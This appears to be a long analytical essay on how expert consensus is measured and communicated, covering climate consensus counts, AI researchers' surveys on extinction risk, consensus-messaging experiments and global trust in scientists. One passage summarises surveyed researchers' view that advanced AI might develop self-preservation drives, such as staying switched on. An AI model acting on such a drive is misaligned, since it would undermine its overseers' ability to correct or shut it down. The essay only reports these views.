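Scientists seldom vote as Condorcet's judges do, so anyone measuring a consensus has to choose what to count. In 2004 Oreskes read the abstracts of 928 papers on global climate change and found none that rejected the view that humans were causing recent warming. John Cook and colleagues (2013) examined 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. About a third took a position on the cause, and 97.1% of those agreed that humans were causing the warming. The team also emailed scientists and asked them to rate their own papers. Around 14% replied, and of the papers they rated as taking a position, 97.2% agreed.

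Critics objected that Cook's team had left out the two-thirds of abstracts that took no position. David Legates and colleagues counted only 41 abstracts, or 0.3% of the total, that explicitly said humans had caused most of the warming. This method treats abstracts that don't mention the cause as if they disputed it. It would make almost any settled fact look disputed, since papers on malaria seldom state that a parasite causes it. The economist Richard Tol argued that tired raters had made errors and that the true figure was nearer 91%. Cook's team answered that his correction assumed some 300 papers rejected the consensus, and that nobody could find those papers. Tol himself said he had no doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supported the view that humans were causing warming.

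Tol also pointed out that many of the papers were about the effects of warming or ways to reduce it. This objection matters more for the value of the count, because a researcher who studies crop yields may mention human-caused warming without ever having examined its cause. Such a researcher is more like one of Goldman's disciples than a separate witness. Lackey would reply that these researchers might notice if the claim kept failing in their own work. They might, but a thousand papers of this kind are still much weaker evidence than a thousand separate investigations.

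Mark Lynas and colleagues (2021) took a random sample of 3,000 from 88,125 more recent papers and found four sceptical of human-caused warming. They estimated the consensus at over 99%. This estimate counts papers with no stated position as part of the consensus, but it stays above 99% if they are left out.

Surveys avoid some of these problems because researchers can ask specialists directly. Krista Myers and colleagues (2021) received replies from 2,780 Earth scientists, about a quarter of those they contacted. Of the 153 whose publications confirmed them as climate experts, 98.7% said that the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity. This figure excludes people who thought humans had only a small effect, whom critics said earlier studies had counted as agreeing.

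The climate consensus also does well on Miller's conditions. The upper atmosphere has cooled while the air near the ground has warmed, a pattern expected from greenhouse gases but not from a brighter sun. Scientists at Exxon, an oil company with strong reason to want a different answer, made projections between 1977 and 2003 that mostly matched the warming that followed. These are better reasons to trust the consensus than the difference between 97% and 99% agreement.

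### What AI specialists think about catastrophic risk

Specialists in artificial intelligence have not reached such agreement about its dangers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed them since 2016, asking what probability they put on "future AI advances causing human extinction" or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of ...". In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

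AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues, received 2,052 replies (10%), and analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites what appears to be the same survey and gives lower and upper quartiles of 1% and 25%. Answers in the middle half therefore differ by a factor of up to 25.

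Nine in ten people did not reply, so the answers may not represent the field. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk is an extreme example of how much this self-selection could matter. Their mean answer to an adapted version of the question was 50.5%. On the other hand, AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

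Experts' answers also depend on how a question is worded. Respondents gave 2042 as the year by which there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. These effects are a reason not to read much into whether the median probability given for extinction is 5% or 10%.

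Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In this method, a panel answers the same questions several times and sees the other members' anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The researchers recruited 272 experts on AI risk, partly through open self-nomination. Of the 826 invitees they could track, 20% completed the survey. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

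The panel on average gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations took no new precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and it fell to 12% if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe here could be a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion or a comparable harm to society. A bad enough cyberattack could cause a loss that large without threatening human survival, so these numbers do not mean that the panel was more pessimistic than AI Impacts' respondents. The experts differed most over how much probability to give to the worst outcomes. They had seen one another's answers, so where they did agree, they were not independent judges in Condorcet's sense.

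For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, to look for the beliefs behind the disagreement. Of the 111 who responded, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% also agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. A newspaper could report either consensus or division, depending on which result it quoted.

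Field found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents saw future AI as a tool that people can always switch off, while others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. He suggests that many sceptics don't know the research on AI safety. Only 21% of his respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. But knowing this idea correlated only weakly (0.23) with rejecting the claim that AI's risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

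More recent evidence also shows experts divided. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, who disagreed about whether AI systems could set off runaway progress by building ever better successors. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers about systems that improve themselves. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% thought it very plausible that such systems would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% thought it not at all plausible.

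*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question and arrived at 10%, the same as the median in the organization's latest survey. The study warns that the models probably echo their training data, which includes published polls of experts. The match therefore adds little evidence beyond those polls.

### What a non-specialist can infer from wide disagreement

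Hanania asks what a non-expert should do with numbers like these when the field "can't agree on anything". The disagreement shows that many specialists are poor judges of this risk. If one researcher gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 25%, they cannot both be well calibrated, so training in machine learning does not by itself make someone's forecast reliable.

Nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, and records on easier questions help only a little. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, so if the proof made with Claude counts, the more confident group assigned 2.7 times as much probability to what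 happened. That is modest evidence that this group understands AI progress better, and weaker evidence about whether it can foresee a catastrophe.

None of this supports treating the risk as negligible. Suppose a reader thinks there is only a 10% chance that the quarter of respondents who put the risk at 25% or more are right, and that the risk is zero if they are wrong. Her estimate should still be at least 2.5%. To get close to zero, she would have to be almost certain that all of them are mistaken, and disagreement from other specialists can't make her that certain.

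Agreement among AI specialists could reflect a shared mistake, since they read the same arguments. Similarly, a survey of people who believe in a prophecy would not give outsiders a reason to assign it a one-in-ten chance of coming true. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. But superforecasters did less well on questions about AI. On average, they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and two systems did so in July 2025. A careful reader could reasonably choose an estimate well below the specialists' median, but the surveys don't justify ignoring the risk.

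Anderson advises suspending judgment where specialists disagree. Here that means suspending judgment about the size of the risk from AI, not acting as if the risk were zero. The forecasts also depend partly on what people are expected to do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill a tenth of the world's population, partly because some expected earlier warning events to lead to protective rules. Forecasters who give a low estimate for that reason are assuming that governments will act, so their estimate is not a reason to leave the rules unwritten.

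## What happens when people are told that experts agree

Climate scientists are almost unanimous that humans are warming the planet, but many people think the scientists are divided. In recent surveys in six European countries, people's average estimate of the share who agree ranged from 65% in the United Kingdom to 71% in Ireland. Researchers have run dozens of experiments to test whether correcting this estimate also changes what people believe about the climate. They use a consensus message, which tells people what share of specialists accept a claim.

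### A typical experiment

Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ran one such experiment with 10,527 people, reported in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. Each participant first estimated the percentage of climate scientists who agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A third of them then read that 97% agree. Another third read this and also read that 88% agree climate change is a crisis. The control group read neither figure. Everyone then gave a second estimate and answered questions about their own beliefs, their worry and their support for public action. Participants were assigned to the groups at random, so the messages are the likely cause of any clear difference between the groups afterwards.

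The first estimates averaged 85%, which is 12 points too low. After the message, the estimates of those who read it were higher than the control group's by 0.47 standard deviations. Psychologists call this measure Cohen's d. To see what it means, imagine 100 members of the control group standing in line from the lowest answer to the highest. A shift of 0.47 would move the person in the middle from 50th place to about 68th, if the answers follow a bell curve. The other effects of the 97% message were much smaller:

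| Answer after the message | Effect (d) | New place of the person in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientists' agreement | 0.47 | 68th |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54th |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 52nd |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52nd |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51st |

The message had little or no effect on support. The data were about 1.6 times as probable if it had no effect as if it had a small one, which is weak evidence either way. Adding the sentence about a crisis made no difference to people's beliefs, worry or support. Participants' first estimates of the figure in that sentence had averaged 84%, so most of them had little to learn from it.

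Experiments on other samples give similar results. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message about the scientific consensus raised people's estimates of scientists' agreement by 0.55 standard deviations and their belief in the scientific facts by 0.12. In a group of 100 people ranked from lowest to highest, these effects would move a person from the middle to about 71st place on the first measure and 55th on the second. The results for climate change and modified food were very similar, but there were too few experiments on vaccination to judge.

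Effect sizes are easier to picture on the scales that participants used. In *Using a News Article to Convey Climate Science Consensus Information*, Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) first tried their materials on 472 students. The control group estimated agreement at 79.5% on average, and students who had read an article mentioning the consensus estimated it at 87.4%, a gap of about eight percentage points and an effect size of 0.55. In their main study, belief in climate change had a standard deviation of 1.27 on a seven-point scale, so an effect size of 0.12 would be about 0.15 of a point.

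Većkalov and colleagues think even shifts this small can be worthwhile, because sending a sentence to millions of people costs almost nothing. Their volunteers, recruited through social media, may also have had less to learn than most people. About two-thirds had a university degree, and their first estimates were well above those in the European surveys. But someone who has already heard the figure learns little from hearing it again, so a campaign won't get the same gain each time it repeats the message.

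### Whether participants only repeat the number

A participant who has just read "97%" and then has to estimate the percentage of experts who agree may type 97. They may remember the number without believing it, or guess that the researchers want to see it. The large effect on estimates would then be weak evidence of what participants think.

*Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* answers this objection by reanalysing data from the 27-country test and from an American experiment with 6,301 participants. Even if every answer at or near 97% came from memory or a wish to please, the message still left people with more accurate estimates than the control group. Participants who answered exactly 97% also reported being more persuaded by the message, and changed their own beliefs slightly more, than those who gave a different number.

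The first finding is the better reply. The second counts against the idea that people were reciting a number they didn't believe, but not against the idea that they wanted to please, since people who wanted to please would repeat the number and also claim to find it persuasive. Većkalov and colleagues mention other studies in which the effect on estimates remained days or weeks later, when participants were less likely to be copying what they had just read. So people do seem to learn the number, although some of the immediate effect may be repetition.

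### The gateway belief model

Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed in 2015 that learning about the consensus sets off further changes. They called this the gateway belief model, and it has three steps:

1. The message raises a person's estimate of how many scientists agree.
2. The higher estimate makes the person more inclined to believe that climate change is happening and that humans are causing it, and to worry about it.
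3. These beliefs and the worry make the person more willing to support public action.

In the second step, people treat agreement among scientists as a sign of how strong the evidence is. The third step is less certain, because someone can accept the science and still think a carbon tax is bad policy.

Each step passes on only part of the change before it, so the effects shrink quickly. Suppose the message raises estimates of agreement by 0.5 standard deviations. If each standard deviation increase in those estimates raises belief by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation increase in belief raises support by 0.3 standard deviations, then support rises by 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03 standard deviations. A two-group experiment needs about 35,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small.

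*A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) combined nine studies with 12,975 participants and estimated all the model's steps together. It found that the model fitted the data well and that the message led to statistically significant increases in belief, worry and support for public action. This need not conflict with the 27-country test, because a statistically significant effect can be small. In that test, plausible effects on support ranged from −0.03 to 0.08, so a true effect of 0.03 would be consistent with both.

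Another reason for caution about the later steps is that researchers assign the message at random but can't assign the change in someone's estimate. People who raise their estimates most may also be more attentive, or trust scientists more, which could explain part of the link between their new estimates and their other answers. A difference in support between people who did and didn't get the message would be better evidence that it works, but researchers have had trouble finding one.

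Rode and colleagues showed 1,048 Americans either a plain statement of the 97% consensus figure, a news article about climate change raising the price of beer, or the same article with two sentences about the consensus near the end. The control group answered the questions before reading anything. The two added sentences raised estimates of scientific agreement about as much as the plain statement did. But neither the statement nor the added sentences changed participants' other attitudes to climate change. In the pilot, by contrast, students who read about the consensus had reported more belief and more concern than the control group.

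### When people judge the expert by the conclusion

The gateway model assumes that people can recognise experts and only need to hear how many agree. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman argued in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011) that people tend to recognise a scientist as an expert when his conclusion fits their values. They asked American adults to imagine that a friend was deciding whether to rely on a book by a scientist. The scientist had a doctorate from one major university, taught at another, and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. Some participants read that he considered climate change an established risk, and others read that he considered the evidence unsettled.

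When the author called climate change an established risk, participants with individualistic values were over 70 percentage points less likely to consider him an expert than those with egalitarian values. When he called the evidence unsettled, the egalitarians were over 50 points less likely to consider him one than the individualists. The researchers found the same pattern for nuclear waste and concealed-handgun laws. If people count experts this way over the years, each side will sincerely believe that most real experts agree with it. A message about the 97% might fail, or even drive the two sides further apart.

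In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, James Druckman and Mary McGrath (2019) pointed out that people can discount a scientist for reasons other than protecting their values. People who want only to be accurate will still give more weight to the sources they find credible, and they may disagree about which sources those are.

A calculation shows how this could happen in Kahan's experiment. Suppose two readers each start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the author is reliable. They assume that reliable authors reach the right conclusion 90% of the time and unreliable ones 50%. The first reader is 90% sure that climate change is a serious risk, and the second is 90% sure that it isn't. The author says that climate change is a serious risk.

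The first reader expects a reliable author to say this 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, and an unreliable one 50% of the time. The probability that the author is reliable therefore rises to 0.82/(0.82 + 0.50), or 62%. The second reader expects a reliable author to say it only 18% of the time, so for this reader the probability falls to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.50), or 26%. Both readers followed the same rule, so if the second is wrong, the mistake was being so sure beforehand.

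If the second reader is updating reasonably, they will change their mind given enough evidence, or evidence from a source they trust, whereas a reader who is protecting their values will look for a way around any evidence. Većkalov and colleagues found no sign that the message polarized people. Right-leaning participants and those with little trust in climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others did, mainly because they had started further from the truth. If a left-leaning and a right-leaning person had both started at 75%, the left-leaning one would probably have moved further.

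People's estimates of expert agreement are also the easiest thing to change. *Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) cites a separate test in some 60 countries, in which consensus messages were effective among liberals but not among other groups. Kahan seems to have been wrong to expect the messages to polarise people in general, but right that politics can affect how people respond to the reported level of agreement.

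### What people infer about the scientists

People who judge a scientist by his conclusion can also judge a whole field by how much its members agree. Orchinik and colleagues tested whether people see near-unanimity as a sign of skill or of shared bias in an experiment with 2,545 Americans. Participants imagined that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans were changing the climate. At each level, participants rated how likely the claim was to be true, how skilled the scientists were, and how likely the scientists were to take a position regardless of the evidence.

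In the control group of 847 participants, belief in human-caused climate change rose by 0.24 points on a 100-point scale for every extra percentage point of agreement among scientists, or about 12 points between 50% and 99% agreement. Participants also judged the agreeing scientists to be more skilled, by 0.15 points for each percentage point of agreement, and more biased, by 0.11. They took agreement as evidence of both skill and bias, which is reasonable if they didn't know how the scientists had come to agree. Democrats and Republicans started from very different beliefs but changed them in broadly similar ways.

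About a quarter of participants believed in climate change less as the stated level of expert agreement rose. At the last step, from 97% to 99%, 54% lowered their belief, but this is probably mostly noise. At 0.24 points for each point of agreement, this step should raise belief by only about half a point, and few people can place themselves that precisely on a 100-point scale. If their answers vary by a few points each time, nearly half would go down at this step even if the message worked on everybody. The quarter whose belief fell over the whole range are harder to explain as noise. Changes in participants' views of the scientists' skill helped predict whose belief rose and whose fell, while party, age and education did not.

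Orchinik and colleagues estimated that 45% of the effect of agreement on belief came through these judgments of the scientists, mostly of their skill. The share was 40% and 9% in two other samples, so its true size is unclear. They also gave some participants a paragraph on the long history of climate science, with no information on how likely human-caused climate change was. This raised belief by about 2.4 points on top of the effect of agreement. A paragraph on the institutions that keep bias in check had no clear effect on belief, and neither paragraph made the scientists seem much less biased. All of these participants were responding to imagined levels of agreement, so the results may not carry over exactly to people who learn the real figure.

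### Vaccines and nuclear power

An experiment in the Czech Republic gives better evidence that a consensus message can change what people do. For *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (2022), Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues surveyed nearly 10,000 doctors and found that about 90% trusted the vaccines. Most of the public thought only about half did. The researchers told the true figure to a randomly chosen part of a sample of about 2,100 people. Over the next nine months, the share who got vaccinated was about four percentage points higher in this group than in the control group.

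This message may have been more powerful than the climate ones for several reasons. The public's estimate was off by about 40 points, compared with 12 for climate. Doctors also know about the decision at hand, and a person who is convinced can act on it the same week, while someone convinced that humans are causing climate change has no single obvious thing to do.

Scientists are less united on nuclear power, which makes it a harder case. In an experiment published in 2026 with about 1,630 Americans, researchers told some participants that 65% of scientists support expanding nuclear energy, and told the others what share of Democrats or of Republicans support it. Those who learned the scientists' figure raised their estimates of scientists' support by about nine points more than the rest. But participants who raised their estimates more also trusted science less and viewed nuclear power less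 favourably, which the researchers took as a possible backfire.

A simpler explanation is that the people who raised their estimates most, who must have started with low ones, may have disliked nuclear power and distrusted scientists all along. The researchers measured these attitudes only after the message, so they can't rule this out. The message also wasn't about a scientific consensus in the usual sense, since a third of scientists did not support expansion. Someone who had guessed 80% would learn that fewer scientists supported expansion than they had thought.

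Participants who learned how many members of their own party supported nuclear power lowered their estimates of that support, which the researchers saw as another possible backfire. But a recent Gallup poll had found only 39% of Democrats in favour, so any Democrat who had guessed 50% and then read a similar figure should have lowered the estimate.

One result counts against a simple version of Kahan's account. The more conservative participants were, the less they raised their estimates of scientists' support for nuclear power, although American conservatives favour it more than liberals do. If people mainly accepted experts whose conclusions they liked, conservatives should have raised their estimates more than liberals did. They may have started with higher estimates and so had less room to raise them, or they may distrust scientists even when scientists agree with them.

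### Messages about artificial intelligence

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two preregistered experiments, meaning that the researchers publicly committed to their methods beforehand. People who read that scientists agreed about AI's benefits gave higher estimates of that agreement. Higher estimates were associated with more favourable beliefs and more hope, which were in turn associated with more support for AI research and more willingness to tell others about it. The indirect effect through beliefs was stronger among people who doubted that scientists can work together effectively, while the one through hope was stronger among people who thought they can. As with the climate studies, such indirect effects are weaker evidence than a direct difference in support between groups.

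Experts are not close to unanimous about the dangers of AI, so a message cannot report a consensus. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about extinction, tested the argument from expert opinion anyway. In 2024 it informally polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, with about 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause human extinction or "substantially disempower" humanity, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave a second estimate. One of the eleven was a dummy that argued only that AI would contribute a great deal to music production.

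In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged. The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates, which was surprising because people who worry about AI often appeal to experts in public.

A reader of the results noticed that the argument gave the experts' estimate as about 5%, while participants' estimates before they read anything had a median of 11% and an average of 24%. Anyone who started at 24% and respected the experts had good reason to lower their estimate. The poor result may therefore mean that people listened to the experts.

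The poll is also too small to rank the arguments with much confidence. About 500 people were divided among eleven arguments, which leaves about 45 for each, of whom around nine would have moved up and seven down. Participants rated the dummy argument about music the third most compelling, so many of them were probably not rating how well an argument supported the claim of danger.

A better test would take people's starting points into account. Half the AI researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey put the risk at 10% or more. Telling people this would alarm someone who had thought the risk was 1% and reassure someone who had thought it was 30%. If both moved halfway towards 10%, the first would go up to 5.5% and the second down to 20%. Their average would fall, so the message would seem to have reduced concern. To find out whether people had believed the experts, researchers would have to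 report results separately for those who started below 10% and those who started above it.

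## What trust in scientists rests on and how much of it there is

Telling people what experts think changes little if they don't trust the experts. Researchers have surveyed people on every inhabited continent about how far they trust scientists. The more detailed surveys break trust into parts, much as the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman did in 1995 to explain trust inside companies.

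### Competence, goodwill and integrity

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to depend on someone, and so to risk harm, without being able to monitor or control what that person does. They thought this willingness comes partly from the truster's general readiness to trust, and partly from beliefs about the other person's competence, goodwill and integrity. Competence, which they called ability, is skill in the matter at hand, so a patient may trust a surgeon to operate but not to choose investments. Goodwill, which they called benevolence, is wanting what is good for the truster, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is keeping to principles that the truster accepts.

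Competence, integrity and goodwill don't always occur together. A tax inspector can have the first two without any goodwill towards the taxpayer, and an affectionate uncle who gives medical advice may have goodwill but no competence. On this definition, integrity also depends on who is judging it. Someone who thinks animal experiments are wrong may doubt the integrity of a researcher who does them, even if the researcher follows every rule of her profession.

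In *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, psychologists in Münster adapted these ideas to experts whom people know only from what they read. Their questionnaire, the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory, has 14 pairs of opposite adjectives, and readers mark where the expert falls between the two words in each pair. Six pairs measure expertise (such as competent–incompetent), four measure integrity (such as honest–dishonest) and four measure benevolence (such as considerate–inconsiderate). They took integrity to mean keeping to the principles of science, a narrower meaning than Mayer's.

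*How Experts' Use of Medical Technical Jargon* points out that the inventory suits online sources because readers can use it to rate authors they know almost nothing about. A high score then shows only that the author seemed trustworthy, and a skilled impostor could also get one. Readers who know so little about an author may not distinguish honesty from kindness. *No harm in being self-corrective* combined the integrity and benevolence items into one measure, and people's answers to them agreed very closely.

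Later scales add openness, which means being transparent and listening to other people. A scientist can be competent, honest and kind and still assume that farmers or patients have nothing to tell her. Outsiders can also observe openness, much as they can apply Anderson's test of whether a speaker responds to objections. Researchers haven't settled whether openness is separate from integrity. *There is not one public* (Bhatti and Wald, 2026) counts it as part of integrity, while *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025) measured it separately.

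That team surveyed 71,922 people and scored their answers from 1 (very low trust) to 5 (very high). Scientists averaged 4.02 for competence, 3.58 for integrity, 3.55 for benevolence and 3.33 for openness. The study's overall score, the mean of these four, was 3.62. It would have been 3.72 on the older three-part scale, which leaves out openness.

People doubt scientists' motives more than their skill. In the 68-country study, 78% thought scientists were qualified to do important research, but only 57% thought most scientists were honest. Most of the rest chose the middle of the honesty scale (31%), and 11% called scientists dishonest. Bhatti and Wald sorted 927 Americans into five groups by how credible they found scientists. All five, including the "Estranged" group, rated scientists' competence above their integrity and goodwill. More degrees and prizes would probably do little to reassure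 the "Estranged" group. Hardwig thought a layperson could raise doubts like theirs without training.

### How the question changes the answer

People can trust science and still doubt the scientific information they hear, because much of it comes from advertisements, newspapers and social media. *The surprising truth about trust in science* (Pearson, 2026) reports two British surveys from 2026 that are consistent with this. In January, UK Research and Innovation, a government funding body, published one in which only 40% of people thought the scientific information they hear is "generally true". In April, another found that 84% had at least some trust in science.

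The word "science" is also vague, since it can mean a method, a set of institutions or the people who work in them. The 68-country team therefore asked about scientists and defined the term for every respondent. They asked about the method separately, and 75% agreed that scientific research is the best way to find out whether something is true. Trust in the method correlated with trust in scientists at 0.47, so one accounts for only about 22% of the variation in the other.

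Americans' opinions have moved in opposite directions on different questions. Americans have become less confident since 2019 that scientists will act in the public's best interests, according to the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington. That question is mainly about goodwill. But the share of Americans who said that science benefits most people rose from 48% to 57% between the 2018 and latest surveys by Wellcome, a British foundation that funds health research, according to Bloomberg's Jason Gale. People may have come to find science more useful while growing more suspicious of scientists.

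Whether trust appears stable or in steep decline can also depend on which survey answers are added together. The General Social Survey has asked Americans about their confidence in the scientific community since 1973. Pearson reports that the share with at least some confidence has stayed above 80% for 50 years, but the share with "a great deal" fell sharply in 2022.

Some of the recent fall in Britain's trust in science could be due to a switch between surveys. The British survey from April put the share with "a lot" of trust in science at 34%, compared with 63% in 2020. But More in Common's *Institutional trust Science* notes that the 2020 figure came from a different survey, conducted by landline with 1,000 people. People who answer a landline are not typical, and people often give more favourable answers to an interviewer than on a form. In Germany, where Wellcome ran both surveys itself,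 the share fell only from 67% to 60%.

Counting the people who hold at least one false belief can be just as misleading, because the total can be high even when a large majority rejects each claim. The Edelman Trust Institute found that 70% of people in 16 countries believed at least one false or unproven health claim. Suppose a survey lists six such claims, 18% of people believe each one, and believing one doesn't make a person more or less likely to believe another. The share who believe none is then 0.82 to the sixth power, or about 30%, so about 70% believe at least one.

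### How much people trust scientists

The 68-country team collected answers between November 2022 and August 2023, in countries with 79% of the world's population. The average was 3.62, between "neither high nor low" and "somewhat high". No country averaged below the midpoint. Albania had the lowest average, 3.05, and Egypt had the highest, 4.30.

The ranking of countries is less reliable than the overall result. The team's checks supported the same four-part structure everywhere, but did not show that a given score means the same level of trust in each country. If people in one country avoid the ends of a scale and people in another prefer them, their averages can differ even if they trust scientists equally. The online survey also missed people without internet access, which may help explain why Nigeria and Kenya scored well above average, while Wellcome found that only 21% of people in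 sub-Saharan Africa had a lot of trust in science.

In most countries the team found little or no evidence that people with a university education trusted scientists more than others did. People on the right trusted scientists less in Canada, Brazil, Italy and the United Kingdom, but in some countries, such as Indonesia and Malaysia, they trusted scientists more or there was no link between politics and trust. Religious people trusted scientists slightly more on average, and the link was positive in Türkiye, Bangladesh and Malaysia.

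Wellcome (2026) surveyed more people, over 140,000 in 140 countries, and can compare them with earlier years. Eurasia Review's *Trust In Science Falls Fastest Among Those Left Behind* gives the results for the 108 countries that took part in all three surveys:

| Answer | 2018 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least some trust in science | 77% | 80% | 72% |
| Little or no trust in science | 13% | 13% | 19% |
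| A lot of trust in scientists | 34% | 43% | 32% |

Trust rose early in the pandemic and then fell below its starting level. It fell most among people short of money. In 2025, 39% of people who said they were living comfortably had a lot of trust in science, compared with 20% of those who found it difficult to get by. Gale reports that these shares had fallen by 10 and 16 points since 2020, so they were about 49% and 36% then. The share with a lot of trust therefore fell by about a fifth among people living comfortably and by more than two-fifths among those who were struggling.

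Wellcome's survey does not show why. Evelyn Gitau of the Science for Africa Foundation told SciDev.Net, in an article republished by Eurasia Review, that people see science could improve their lives but find that it doesn't. In Kenya, she said, people who wanted a COVID-19 vaccine faced short supplies and online registration that was hard to use. Consistent with this, Wellcome found that people with a lot of confidence in their country's hospitals and clinics were more likely to trust science a lot (43%, compared with 26% overall). But the link could also arise because some people trust institutions in general more than others do.

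Trends in trust vary by region and country. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Umfrage in über 100 Ländern* reports that trust in western and southern Europe was higher in 2025 than in 2018, while in sub-Saharan Africa it fell in every survey. In Brazil, the share of people with at least some trust rose from 64% to 74% between 2018 and 2025, but in Chile it fell from 81% to 63% between 2020 and 2025.

Pew has the most detailed recent figures for the United States. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a survey of 5,111 adults from October 2025. Of these, 77% were at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public's interest, down from 87% in April 2020 but up from 73% in 2023. The figure was 90% among Democrats, almost the same as in 2020, and 65% among Republicans, whose confidence dropped by 22 points between April 2020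 and December 2021 and has barely recovered.

Some of the gap between the parties may come from people changing party rather than changing their minds about scientists. The political scientist James Druckman told Pearson that over several decades religious people, who trust science less on average, have moved towards the Republicans, and graduates towards the Democrats. For example, suppose two parties each have 100 members, 80 of whom trust scientists. If 15 members who trust scientists leave the first party for the second, and 15 who distrust them move the other way, the first party will have 65 members who trust scientists and the second 95, without anyone changing their opinion. But party-switching can't explain why confidence fell in the country as a whole, and it is probably too slow to explain most of a 22-point drop in 20 months.

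### Whether trust in science is in crisis

President Trump said in a 2025 executive order that confidence in scientists had fallen significantly over five years. Pearson reports that his administration has used the idea that science is untrustworthy as one reason for cutting research budgets. Pew Research Center's figures do show a fall over roughly that period. But Pew also found that confidence in all eight groups it asked about fell between 2020 and 2023, and that scientists still rank at or near the top, level with the military and far above business leaders and elected officials. Much of the fall in confidence in scientists may therefore reflect a loss of faith in institutions generally.

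Large majorities of people worldwide trust scientists. Trust has fallen eight points since 2020, but three of those points had been gained during the pandemic. "Crisis" is therefore the wrong word for trust worldwide, and Mark Henderson, a director at Wellcome, also rejected it when he presented Wellcome's results. The decline is still real, since the share of people with little or no trust rose from 13% to 19%. Among American Republicans, the loss has been large and lasting.

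A small minority can also do a lot of harm. Measles spreads so easily that about 95% of people must be immune to prevent outbreaks, so a trusting majority of 72% would be far too small if everyone else refused the vaccine. Gale reports that the United States had almost 3,900 cases in 2026, its worst outbreak in three decades.

However, many people accept vaccines without strong trust in science, and some refuse them despite having it. Wellcome asked people what they do when a doctor or nurse recommends a vaccine. About a third (34%) said they want it immediately, 48% prefer to think about it, and 15% don't get vaccines at all. Only 36% of those who want it immediately had a lot of trust in science, compared with 18% of those who never vaccinate. This pattern fits the model of Mayer and his colleagues, in which a person's decision to rely on someone depends on the risks they see as well as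 on trust.

### The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is the US agency that tracks disease outbreaks and recommends vaccines. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had spent years campaigning against vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. In June he dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. In August the White House fired the agency's director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after she took office.

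Harvard's school of public health and the de Beaumont Foundation polled 2,205 adults in March and April 2026 and compared the results with a poll from early 2025. HealthDay (2026) gives the shares who trust the CDC's health recommendations, and the polling company SSRS also gives the figures for state and local health departments:

| Whose trust in what | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
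| All adults, in the CDC | 77% | 50% | −27 |
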